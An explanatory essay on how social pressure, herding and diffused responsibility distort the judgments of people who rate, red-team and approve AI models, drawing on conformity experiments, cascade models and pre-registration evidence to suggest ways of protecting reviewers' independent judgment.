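# Social pressure on the people who oversee AI systems, and how to protect their judgment

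## Who oversees AI systems, and how other people affect their judgments

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does, judging whether it is safe or good enough, and stepping in when it is not. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems the law classes as high-risk. Developers of large models also rely on it before release, because automated tests miss some problems. An overseer is anyone whose judgment is used to catch faults in an AI system. Overseers have colleagues, managers and clients, and people often shift their judgments toward those of the people around them or keep unwelcome judgments to themselves.

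Four kinds of people oversee a model before the public can use it. Raters are paid to label, score or compare model outputs. For example, a rater might read two answers to a question about mixing painkillers and mark the better one. Red-teamers try to make a model fail or misbehave so that the developer learns of faults before release. One might spend a week trying to get working malware out of a model that should refuse. A safety reviewer uses the test results to judge how dangerous the model is. The reviewer might assess whether it helps a novice enough with a dangerous pathogen to cross a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. The release committee, which can be a single officer, decides whether to release the model.

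Judgments lose detail as they pass along this chain. Raters' choices feed into training and into evaluation scores. The red-teamer's malware becomes an entry in a report, with a severity grade. The safety reviewer reads the scores and the report and writes an assessment of a few pages, and the committee reads the assessment or its summary. If the red-teamer privately thought "severe" but wrote "moderate", the safety reviewer has little chance of noticing, and the committee sees a model with no severe findings.

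Research on what makes oversight work has mostly dealt with systems already in use. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a loop in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. They call for at least three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and can send a system back for retraining, and compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. An overseer who finds a risk they cannot fix reports it to another layer. Whether they do so depends partly on their authority and skill but also, according to Gaube and colleagues, on their willingness to act and the economic or reputational harm that acting could cause. When the researchers tried their template on a hiring system, writing down everyone's duties revealed a risk of diffused responsibility between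 two designated overseers.

The philosopher Sarah Sterz and colleagues propose a shorter test with four conditions, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises. An effective overseer has the means to intervene (causal power), knows enough to recognise the risk (epistemic access), controls their own conduct (self-control) and wants to do the job properly (fitting intentions). Other people can weaken more than one of these. A reviewer who treats colleagues' confidence as evidence has worse epistemic access than they think. A reviewer who fears losing a contract may know exactly what is wrong and still not want to say it.

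### Five forms of influence

These effects have separate names because they work differently.

- Informational influence: a person changes their judgment because they take others' opinions as evidence. A rater sees that four colleagues preferred answer A and concludes that A must be better.
- Normative influence: a person changes the judgment they state, to avoid disapproval or to fit in. A safety reviewer who still thinks the model dangerous votes "acceptable" because everyone else at the table has.
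- Reputational pressure: the expected cost to one's standing, job or contracts of stating an unwelcome judgment. An outside red-teamer softens a severity grade in the month when the developer renews contracts.
- Escalation of commitment: people hold to a course because of what they have already invested in it, despite bad news. A release committee answers a failed safety test with a patch and the same launch date, because the model took a year to build.
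- Group polarization: discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned. Five reviewers arrive thinking the model is probably safe, and leave having cancelled a round of tests that each of them wanted that morning.

Herding, which means following earlier judgments against one's own evidence, is what informational influence can lead to when people judge one after another.

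Informational and normative influence can produce the same vote but need different remedies. Informational influence changes what a reviewer believes. A secret ballot does not correct this, because the reviewer will sincerely write the group's answer. The remedy has to come earlier, either by recording the reviewer's judgment before they hear anyone else's or by giving them evidence of their own. Normative influence changes only what the reviewer says, so a private channel can recover their honest judgment even after the meeting. Informational influence is not always a fault, since a reviewer who ignored what colleagues know would often do worse.

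### Asch's line experiments

*Opinions and Social Pressure*, by the social psychologist Solomon Asch (1955), reports the best-known measurements of how a group affects a person's judgment. Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and called out, in turn, which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one were confederates following the experimenter's instructions. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else before he answered. On 12 of the 18 trials, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer, off by at least three quarters of an inch. The 123 subjects went along with the wrong answer on 36.8% of those 12 trials, while people who judged the lines alone made errors less than 1% of the time.

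People varied widely around this average. Asch's full account, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), reports that 29 of the 123 subjects never gave in, while about 27% gave in on eight or more of the twelve trials. Most answers overall were still correct. When Asch ran 36 misleading trials with 19 new subjects, the error rate stayed about the same throughout, and those who held out early mostly continued to do so.

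Interviews afterwards revealed both kinds of influence. Some subjects who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others suspected that the group was just following its first speaker, but went along anyway. Some subjects came to believe the majority but still reported what they saw because they thought that was their job, which is roughly what one would want from a safety reviewer. All those who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which suggests that asking reviewers whether they felt pressured is a weak check.

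A few people were enough to create the pressure. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two, and 31.8% against three. Larger majorities, up to fifteen, added little. If this carries over to AI oversight, a panel of four is big enough to put nearly full pressure on its one doubter.

When one other person in the room gave the correct answers, Asch's subjects made only a quarter as many errors. Much of this benefit came from hearing someone disagree with the majority, whether or not that person was right. When Asch instructed one confederate to choose a line that was even further off than the majority's, errors dropped to 9%. A dissenter whose wrong answer was closer to the truth than the majority's helped less, reducing the majority's effect by about a third.

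Subjects lost the benefit of a partner's support once the partner joined the majority. During the six trials in which the partner answered correctly, 18 of 27 subjects stayed completely independent. After the partner switched, errors rose to about the level of subjects who had faced the majority alone throughout. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room for an appointment. A colleague who shares a doubt beforehand and then votes with the majority may leave the remaining doubter no better off than if the colleague had never spoken.

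### Telling changed beliefs from changed statements

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) defined normative influence as pressure to conform to another's positive expectations, and informational influence as accepting what another says as "evidence about reality". Asch's subjects spoke in front of the group, so his main result mixes the two, and Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate them.

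Their 101 students at New York University did the line task twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory, for a total of 24 trials on which the others were wrong. Some sat face to face with three confederates. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and saw lights that supposedly showed the other subjects' answers. Some wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's. Other students, also behind partitions, were told that the five most accurate of twenty groups would win theatre tickets.

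| Condition | Errors face to face (of 24) | Errors behind partitions (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| No written answer first | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote an answer on a pad, erased it after each trial | no such condition | 3.90 |
| Wrote answers on an unsigned sheet that nobody collected | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote answers on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| No written answer first, group competing for a prize | no such condition | 12.47 |

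The partitions removed only about a sixth of the errors. Deutsch and Gerard took the remaining errors as a sign of informational influence, since people who judge alone make almost none. They also admitted that many students did not realize their answers were anonymous, so the figure probably understates how many errors real anonymity would remove.

Errors fell further when people wrote their answers down first, by about a third with the erasable pad and by roughly two thirds to three quarters with the sheets of paper, signed or unsigned. Deutsch and Gerard suggest that people feel bound by what they have written, and more so when they think others might see it. Sticking to the first answer helped on the line task because that answer was nearly always right, but a safety reviewer's first answer may well be wrong, and a colleague may have the missing fact. The results therefore support having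 reviewers write down a first judgment that they can openly revise.

The prize group's results are worrying because these students stood to gain from accuracy, yet they made more than twice as many errors as those without a prize. Seven of the fifteen said unprompted that they had felt an obligation to the other members, while nobody without the prize said anything similar. A team working toward a shared launch date has more in common with the prize group than with four strangers behind partitions, although fifteen students are weak evidence for this comparison.

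Results from other tests of private answers differ on the size of the effect. In a variation with 14 subjects, Asch let the real subject write his answers while the majority kept answering aloud, and errors fell to 12.5%. Thirteen of the 14 still assumed that the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's, so even these answers were not fully private.

A later experiment measured both influences in the same people. In *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018) had 21 women judge shades of grey on a 100-point scale after hearing three confederates, whose wrong answers were about 15 points off. The wrong answers pulled the women's judgments about 1.5 points toward the group when they typed them privately, and about 4.3 points when they spoke them aloud. The private shift is a change of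 belief, and the extra 2.8 points, the normative part, are what people said without believing it. With so few subjects the split is imprecise, and the study could not establish statistically that the normative part was larger. Because the same people showed both effects, a review that guards against only one kind of influence leaves the other in place.

### How well the findings have held up

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 experiments that used Asch's line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, participants followed the wrong majority on 29% of trials. In strict replications the average was 25%, below Asch's own figure. Results for single experiments ranged from 0 to 60%. Conformity in the American studies had declined since the 1950s. It was higher when the lines were harder to tell apart, and also in countries whose culture puts the group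 before the individual, which is relevant to developers with raters in several countries.

Bond and Smith found that whether the majority would learn a subject's answer made no significant difference to conformity across the American studies, which fits poorly with Asch's result from 14 subjects. Only 14 of the 133 experiments kept the answer from the majority, so this is weak evidence against anonymity, but it is a reason not to treat anonymity as proven to work.

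In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's conformity experiment at the University of Bern with five confederates, analysed 202 subjects, and found that people still follow the group. Subjects who earned nothing for accuracy did so on 33% of the misleading trials, compared with 25% for those who received one Swiss franc for each correct answer. They also measured intelligence, self-esteem, need for approval and five broad personality traits, but only openness was clearly linked with resisting the group. A chair therefore has little basis for picking reviewers who will resist group pressure.

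Franzen and Mader review earlier studies, which found mixed effects of payment on conformity. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) had 90 people identify suspects and offered some of them a prize for accuracy. The prize roughly halved conformity on easy items and raised it on hard ones. Bhanot and Williamson (2020) paid 391 people online for correct trivia answers, and payment made them choose the most popular answer more often. One plausible explanation is that people who badly want to be right rely on others' answers when a question is hard. If so, paying for accuracy would weaken normative influence but strengthen informational influence, and it could increase conformity when people judge whether a model is dangerous, because that question is hard.

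### What carries over to AI review

At least 105 of Bond and Smith's 133 experiments used students. In most experiments where the relationship is known, the people in the majority were strangers to the participant. The task was trivial, took minutes, and had an obvious answer. The first two of these limits may matter less than they seem to. Bond and Smith found no difference in conformity between student and other samples, and little between friends and strangers. In one of Asch's groups, participants often faced acquaintances and sometimes friends, and their error rate did not differ significantly from that of the other groups.

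A bigger gap is that the subjects' answers had no consequences for them. No subject had a manager in the room, a contract up for renewal or a year of work invested in the answer. The confederates also gave no arguments, whereas reviewers argue for hours. Line experiments therefore provide evidence about informational and normative influence, but almost none about reputational pressure, escalation of commitment or group polarization. One small study that Franzen and Mader describe is closer to a real meeting. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) asked 58 people for their views on a local political issue. Of those who then discussed it face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information contradicting their view.

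Very little of the experimental work on social pressure has used people who oversee AI systems. Faas and colleagues held four workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check the marks that an AI model had given to 82 student answers. The participants wanted more exchange with other overseers, which is reasonable but would also expose them to their colleagues' opinions. The researchers used the workshops to design better interfaces and did not measure whether anyone's judgment shifted. Most estimates of the size of social pressure in AI review therefore come from studies of other groups, such as students comparing lines or panels voting on new drugs. These studies give good reason to expect the effect in a release committee, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many of its votes would change.

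## What is lost when reviewers do not judge independently

A panel is usually more reliable than one reviewer because its members make different mistakes, and the majority can outvote each mistake. Reviewers who copy each other make the same mistakes, so the panel loses much of this advantage. To get an idea of how much, suppose nine safety reviewers must call a model "safe" or "dangerous", both answers are equally likely at the outset, and each reviewer working alone is right 70% of the time. These figures are made up, but they allow a fair comparison between different ways of voting.

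### Nine independent votes

If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and vote without hearing each other, all three are right 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of the time. Exactly two are right 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. The same calculation gives 84% for five reviewers, 90% for nine and 98% for twenty-five.

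The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, in 1785. If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right increases as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

Both conditions matter. If a problem fools most people, so that each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine reviewers is right just 27% of the time, and adding reviewers lowers that figure further. A dangerous ability that the standard tests miss could be such a problem.

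### Voting in turn

The nine could instead vote aloud, one after another, with each taking the earlier votes into account. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modeled what happens when people decide in sequence like this. Everyone in these models reasons correctly and wants only to be right. In the simplest version by Bikhchandani and colleagues, each person has private evidence pointing one way or the other, and sees the earlier votes but not the evidence behind them. Anyone who finds both answers equally likely tosses a coin.

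Suppose the model is dangerous. The first reviewer has only their own evidence, so they vote "dangerous" 70% of the time. The second reviewer can infer the first one's evidence from that vote. If the second reviewer's own evidence agrees, they vote the same way. If it conflicts, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and they toss a coin.

| First two votes | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both "dangerous" (right) | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) | 59.5% |
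| Both "safe" (wrong) | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) | 19.5% |
| One of each | the remainder | 21.0% |

If the first two reviewers have both voted "safe" and the third has evidence of danger, that evidence cancels the first vote. The second vote still favours "safe", but more weakly, because it may have come from a coin toss. The third reviewer therefore calculates a 57% chance that the model is safe and votes "safe", as they would have done with the opposite evidence. The fourth reviewer learns nothing from this vote, so they are in the same position and vote "safe" too, as does everyone after them. This is an informational cascade, in which people rationally follow the earlier votes whatever their own evidence shows.

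If the first two votes differ, they cancel out and the third reviewer starts afresh. Each pair of votes therefore leads to a correct cascade 59.5% of the time, a wrong one 19.5% of the time, and a new start 21% of the time. This means that 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%, of cascades are wrong. Nine reviewers reach the wrong verdict 10% of the time when they vote independently and about 25% of the time when they vote in turn, which is hardly better than the 30% error rate of a single reviewer.

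When reviewers vote in turn, unanimity is also weak evidence that the verdict is right. In this example, 79% of panels are unanimous, because everyone else follows the first two reviewers when their votes match, and a quarter of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. Nine independent reviewers would be unanimous only 4% of the time, but those verdicts would almost never be wrong.

Banerjee gives a more extreme example with 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Restaurant A has a slight edge in reputation (51% to 49%), but 99 people have private evidence that B is better. The one person with evidence for A chooses first. The second person's evidence cancels the first person's, so they choose A for its slight edge, and all 100 people end up at A. If the second person had followed their own evidence, everyone after them would have gone to B. People who did not yet know their place in the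 queue might therefore all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. All of this is informational influence, so protecting dissenters would not have helped.

The assumptions matter a good deal. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, survey three decades of work on what happens when they change, and several of the changes correspond to choices that a chair can make:

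- Someone who trusts their own evidence too much can help the group. If every reviewer who is torn goes with their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, the share of wrong verdicts drops from 25% to about 16%.
- A slightly better first speaker can make the panel worse. If the first reviewer is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, the second reviewer always defers, and so does everyone else. The panel is then wrong 29% of the time. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, had its judges vote in inverse order of seniority, which limits this problem, although cascades can still form.
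- Finer answers leave more information behind. A reviewer who sees evidence of danger could report a 70% chance of danger, and a second reviewer with conflicting evidence would then report 50%. Everyone can work out what both of them saw. Cascades generally do not arise when each answer shifts with the evidence behind it.
- If reviewers can see each other's evidence and not only the votes, later reviewers can add it all up, and a large enough group settles on the right answer.

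Cascades are also fragile. One new test result that everyone sees can overturn a long run of identical votes, because the whole run may rest on the evidence of two people.

A reviewer often benefits from copying a colleague. One who judges late in the queue is right 75% of the time by joining the others and 70% of the time alone. But copying hurts the rest of the panel, which never learns what that reviewer knew. If one of the nine reviewers is a specialist who is right 95% of the time, the whole panel does better by deferring to the specialist, because a majority of nine independent votes, including the specialist's, would be right 93.5% of the time. However, it is difficult for the panel to identify the specialist correctly.

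The 25% figure is not a forecast for a real committee, because real reviewers give reasons as well as votes, and few work out probabilities like the people in these models. Measured herding looks milder. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2020) estimates that 9% of the votes cast in sequence on US drug panels went against the voter's own assessment.

### How many reviewers a panel is worth

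Secret ballots would prevent cascades, but they would not make the nine reviewers independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, votes that do not influence each other can still be wrong together if they have a common cause, such as shared evidence or a shared method. For example, all nine safety reviewers may read the same test report. If one report in ten leads most readers to the wrong conclusion, even a panel of thousands would be right at most about 90% of the time.

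Correlation measures how strongly reviewers' errors coincide. At a correlation of 0, one reviewer being wrong does not change the chance that another is wrong, and at 1 they are always wrong together. Suppose each reviewer is wrong 30% of the time and the average correlation between two reviewers' errors is 0.3. When one reviewer is wrong, the chance that another is also wrong rises from 30% to 51%.

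A formula from survey sampling turns this into an effective number of reviewers. Let each reviewer give a danger score, and average the scores. With n independent reviewers, the variance of the average (a measure of how much it moves around by chance) is 1/n of one reviewer's variance. If the reviewers' errors have an average correlation r, the variance is (1 + (n−1)r)/n of one reviewer's. The number of independent reviewers who would give an equally steady average is therefore

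n / (1 + (n−1)r).

For nine reviewers and r = 0.3 this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.3) = 9 / 3.4, or about 2.6.

| Average correlation | 3 reviewers | 9 reviewers | 30 reviewers | No limit on reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 30 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

When the correlation between reviewers is 0.3, going from nine reviewers to thirty adds less than half the information one independent reviewer would provide. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 nearly doubles the information from the original nine, so money for a bigger panel may be better spent on a second, separately designed test.

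Panels of AI judges that never see each other's verdicts provide the clearest evidence that errors can be correlated without social pressure. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs relate, using pairs that 100 people had already labelled. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, close to the 30% in the example above. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8%, whereas nine equally good judges voting independently would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent.

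People did better on the same questions, though they were not fully independent either. Treating human annotators as interchangeable, Kohli estimates that ten of them were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The questions were short language puzzles, and the figure could be quite different for people who have all read the same safety report.

A panel's effective number also depends on what the panel is for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used similar sentence tasks and found that 32 AI judges were still worth only about two votes when each answer counted as right or wrong. When the task was to reproduce how human opinion splits on each item, the same panels were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 AI judges were worth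 about 2.6 votes, but the panel outperformed every one of its members. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the panel, but nobody would know which judge that was without an answer key.

When reviewers do not judge independently, their agreement is hard for someone reading the finished review to interpret. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) use the term "spurious herding" for people who act alike because they face similar problems with similar information. They warn that it may be impossible to distinguish spurious herding from imitation in the data. Nine votes that a model is safe could result from pressure, copying, a faulty test that everyone trusted, or the model actually being safe.

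### When it pays to object

So far every reviewer has voted for the answer they thought more likely. A reviewer deciding whether to object in a meeting also has to think about the consequences for themselves. Suppose a reviewer who objects to a model that turns out to be harmless loses k in standing or goodwill, and one who stays silent about a model that turns out to be harmful suffers b in blame or guilt. Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the chance of harm.

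Objecting costs them k only if there is no harm, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × k. Silence costs them b only if there is harm, so its expected cost is q × b. Objecting is the cheaper choice when q × b is greater than (1 − q) × k, which is the same as saying that

q > k / (k + b).

With k = 1 and b = 9, the threshold is 1/10, so a reviewer who is solely responsible will object whenever they put the chance of harm above 10%.

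If the same reviewer sits on a panel of nine that shares the blame equally, their share of b falls from 9 to 1 and their threshold for objecting rises to 50%. A reviewer who sees a 30% chance of serious harm would object if they were alone but says nothing on the panel, although the evidence and the danger to the public are the same. The threshold also rises in smaller groups, to 18% for two people and 25% for three. This is one form of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group bears or feels less responsibility than they would alone.

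One way to bring the threshold back to 10% is to cut the reviewer's penalty for a false alarm to a ninth of its current size. Another is to give one named person full blame for a missed harm in a particular area, such as biological weapons. But people have little reason to be selective if false alarms carry no penalty, and a person who bears all the blame may object to everything.

The formula makes two generous assumptions. The first is that a correct objection does the reviewer no harm, but a reviewer who delays a launch may annoy colleagues even when they are right. If the reviewer loses k either way, the threshold becomes k / b, which is 11% for a solely responsible reviewer and 100% for the one on the panel, who would gain nothing by objecting even if they were certain. The second assumption is that an objection works. If the committee ignores half of all objections and the objector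 still shares the blame, the threshold for a solely responsible reviewer rises from 10% to 18%.

Responsibility can also diffuse when each person would suffer the full harm of a miss, because everyone can hope that someone else will speak. Suppose that all nine reviewers know the model is harmful, that anyone who speaks loses 1 point, and that each reviewer loses 9 points if nobody speaks. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If the reviewers all behave alike and cannot coordinate, they reach an equilibrium in which the chance that the other eight all stay silent is one in nine, so each reviewer expects to lose as much by speaking as by staying silent. Each then stays silent 76% of the time, and nobody speaks about 8% of the time, whereas a lone reviewer would always speak. The remedy is to decide beforehand whose job it is to speak.

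### Why being wrong together is safer

The costs k and b depend on what other people have already said. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that a manager who cares about their reputation can do best by copying another manager's investment and ignoring their own information. In the model, only some managers are skilled, and nobody knows which, including the managers. Skilled managers tend to see the same thing because their information reflects the truth, while unskilled managers see random noise. Disagreement between two managers therefore suggests that at least one of them lacks skill.

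The same logic applies to two safety reviewers. Suppose half of all reviewers are skilled. Skilled reviewers all read the evidence the same way and are right 80% of the time, while the others are right half the time by luck. The first reviewer has said "safe". The employer takes what the second reviewer says at face value, later learns the truth, and estimates the chance that the second reviewer is skilled:

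| Second reviewer | Turned out right | Turned out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Disagreed with the first | 53% | 13% |

Everyone starts at 50%, so a reviewer falls only slightly for being wrong with others but very far for being wrong alone. In the formula for objecting, k is 52 points, because objecting when the model is safe leaves the second reviewer at 13% instead of 65%. b is only 7 points, because silence when the model is dangerous leaves them at 46% instead of 53%. The threshold is therefore 52 / (52 + 7), or about 88%. A second reviewer whose own evidence points to danger puts the chance of danger at 50% after hearing the first, and so says "safe".

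An employer who realised that the second reviewer was copying would learn nothing from agreement, so the reviewer's reputation would stay at 50%. If the employer still took an objection as honest, objecting would lower that reputation to 33% on average, so copying would remain the better choice.

Giving reviewers different evidence is not enough to remove the reputational motive to copy one another. Scharfstein and Stein believed that this kind of herding requires skilled people to make similar errors. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000), a comment on their paper, showed that this condition matters only in a special case, such as when both answers look exactly equally likely at the start. If a panel begins with even a slight lean toward "safe" and the first reviewer says "safe", the second can have a reason to copy even when skilled reviewers make unrelated errors.

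The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that people with a high reputation herd less, because they trust their own evidence more and can better survive a bad outcome. If that is right, new hires and contractors are the reviewers with the most to lose from objecting alone.

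## Fixing the criteria before the results are known

When a reviewer objects alone, colleagues see a personal judgment and can blame the reviewer if it turns out to be wrong. Pre-registration removes much of that risk. Before anyone has seen results, the committee records in a dated document what a test will measure and which result leads to which decision. If a committee agrees in March that any model scoring above a certain limit gets stronger safeguards, a reviewer who reports a higher score in June is applying the committee's own rule. Anyone who wants to release the model anyway has to explain why the rule they accepted no longer holds.

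If a rule cut the penalty for a false alarm to a quarter of its current level, the reviewer who shares the blame on a panel of nine would need to be only 20% sure of a problem before objecting, down from 50%.

With an advance rule, a manager who wants a lenient limit must also argue for it before the test, without knowing whether the model will exceed it. This protection is incomplete, because developers can often roughly predict the result from earlier versions, and a team that expects a bad result can push for a weak rule. Pre-registration also does little about informational influence, because if everyone trusts a faulty test, they will write it into the rule.

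### What the record must contain

The record needs to settle the points people would otherwise argue about once they know the results. The example entries below are for a developer that wants to know whether a model can break into computer networks.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model break into a typical company network without expert help? |
| Test | A named set of intrusion tasks, with the tools and time the model gets, and its safeguards switched off |
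| Sample | 50 tasks, one attempt each, no tasks added or dropped later |
| Analysis | Share of tasks completed, with a 95% interval by a named method; two people score unclear cases without knowing the total |
| Threshold | 20%, compared with the upper end of the interval |
| Decision for each outcome | Below: release with standard safeguards. Above: no release until stronger safeguards are in place. Test breaks down: treat as above |
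| Who may change the record | A named officer who is not responsible for the launch date |
| How they disclose a change | A dated note with the old wording, the new wording, the reason, and which results people had already seen |

Outsiders also need to be able to check when the criteria were set. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI evaluations, asks for a publicly verifiable plan, written before the evaluation, that states the evaluation's scope, its intended claims and how its designers will select tasks. Publishing a plan can be dangerous when the test concerns weapons. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends that national AI safety institutes keep such plans in access-controlled repositories and have independent experts review the methods before data collection begins.

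### Eight successes out of fifty

Suppose the limit is 20% and the model completes 8 of the 50 tasks. Its estimated success rate is 16%, under the limit. But 50 tasks are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from roughly 8% to 29%. The model passes if the rule compares the estimate with the limit, but fails if it uses the upper end of the interval instead.

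Both rules are defensible. A committee that has already seen the 8 successes can therefore pick whichever one gives the answer it wants, and its members may sincerely believe that they chose on principle. Before the test, they would have to choose by looking at the mistakes each rule makes. With 50 tasks, a model passes the first rule with 9 or fewer successes and the second with 4 or fewer, which gives these chances of passing:

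| Model's true success rate | Passes if the estimate must be below 20% | Passes if the upper end must be below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99% | 90% |
| 10% | 98% | 43% |
| 20% | 44% | 2% |
| 25% | 16% | 0.2% |

The first rule passes one in six models whose true success rate is 25%. The second almost never passes such a model, but it holds back more than half of the models whose true rate is only 10%. Which mistake is worse depends on the harm. A larger test reduces the conflict between the rules. With about 400 tasks, a model that succeeded on 16% would pass both.

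Smaller choices can also decide whether a model passes. With 5 successes, the upper end of the usual two-sided interval is about 21%, so the model fails the stricter rule. An equally respectable one-sided 95% bound is just under 20%, so the model passes. The sample also needs to be fixed in advance, because repeated tries raise the chance of passing. A model whose true rate is exactly 20% passes the first rule 44% of the time, but if the team may try a fresh set of 50 tasks after each failure, the chance of passing rises to 69% within two tries and 83% within three.

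Repeated attempts at the same task also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) corrects for this with the formula that gave the effective number of reviewers on a panel. If attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, five attempts at each of ten tasks provide as much evidence as about 17 independent trials.

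For rare harms, even a clean test result may be weak evidence of safety. A model that succeeds on none of 50 tasks could still have a true success rate of almost 6%. Kaur calculates that a test needs 299 independent trials to keep the chance of a false all-clear below 5% when the true rate is one in a hundred, and 2,995 when it is one in a thousand. A developer can calculate the number of trials needed before testing and record that a clean result will not be enough by itself. Readers can seldom check such claims afterwards. In nine public model reports by leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials.

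### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Medicine has the longest experience with registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had entered the plans for all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

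The split between unregistered and registered trials falls exactly at the year 2000 in these data, so anything else that changed around then could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a change in the use of placebos, since about the same share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). They could not rule out improvements in ordinary care, which make a new drug's benefit harder to show, or the institute's closer involvement in trial design. Registering a trial before publication is also a weaker safeguard than registering it before the results are known. Twelve of the 25 later trials had started before the 1997 law that created the registry, so they cannot have registered at the outset.

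The registered trials themselves provide more direct evidence. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their declared main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the trials could have reported success, close to the earlier 57%. A developer that runs twenty safety tests has the same freedom unless it says beforehand which ones will decide the release.

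Psychologists have tried a stricter method called the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap arises because journals prefer positive findings, and researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they are less sure of, so the gap does not measure the effect of registration alone. The equivalent in AI review would be a release committee that approves the test plan, and the consequences of each result, before testing starts.

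AI developers and researchers rarely fix their criteria before they know the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The study examined how safety scores change when a model runs inside software that structures its work, and found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it. The researchers pre-registered their plan, hid from the scorers which set-up had produced each answer, and reported every departure from the plan.

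Several other proposals have appeared since late 2025. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI publishing venues should require pre-registration, though it acknowledges that researchers who have used it report more stress and longer projects. For studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* asks for samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase in ability that would matter. It would also require developers who claim safety to show that the effect lies within limits they set beforehand, because a small study can easily miss a real effect and report "no significant difference." Kaur wants developers to register harm categories, detectable rates, sampling and decision criteria before they make deployment decisions. These remain proposals, and the evidence that registration changes results comes from other fields.

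### Safety frameworks as advance commitments

A published safety framework, which lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one calls for, is the closest thing most developers have to a pre-registered release decision. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks.

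Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is useful to compare with the list above because it has a detailed public history. It does well on the last two items. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect and logs what changed. However, the people who propose changes also approve the company's risk reports and make the final release decisions, so the policy lacks the separation that would best protect a reviewer.

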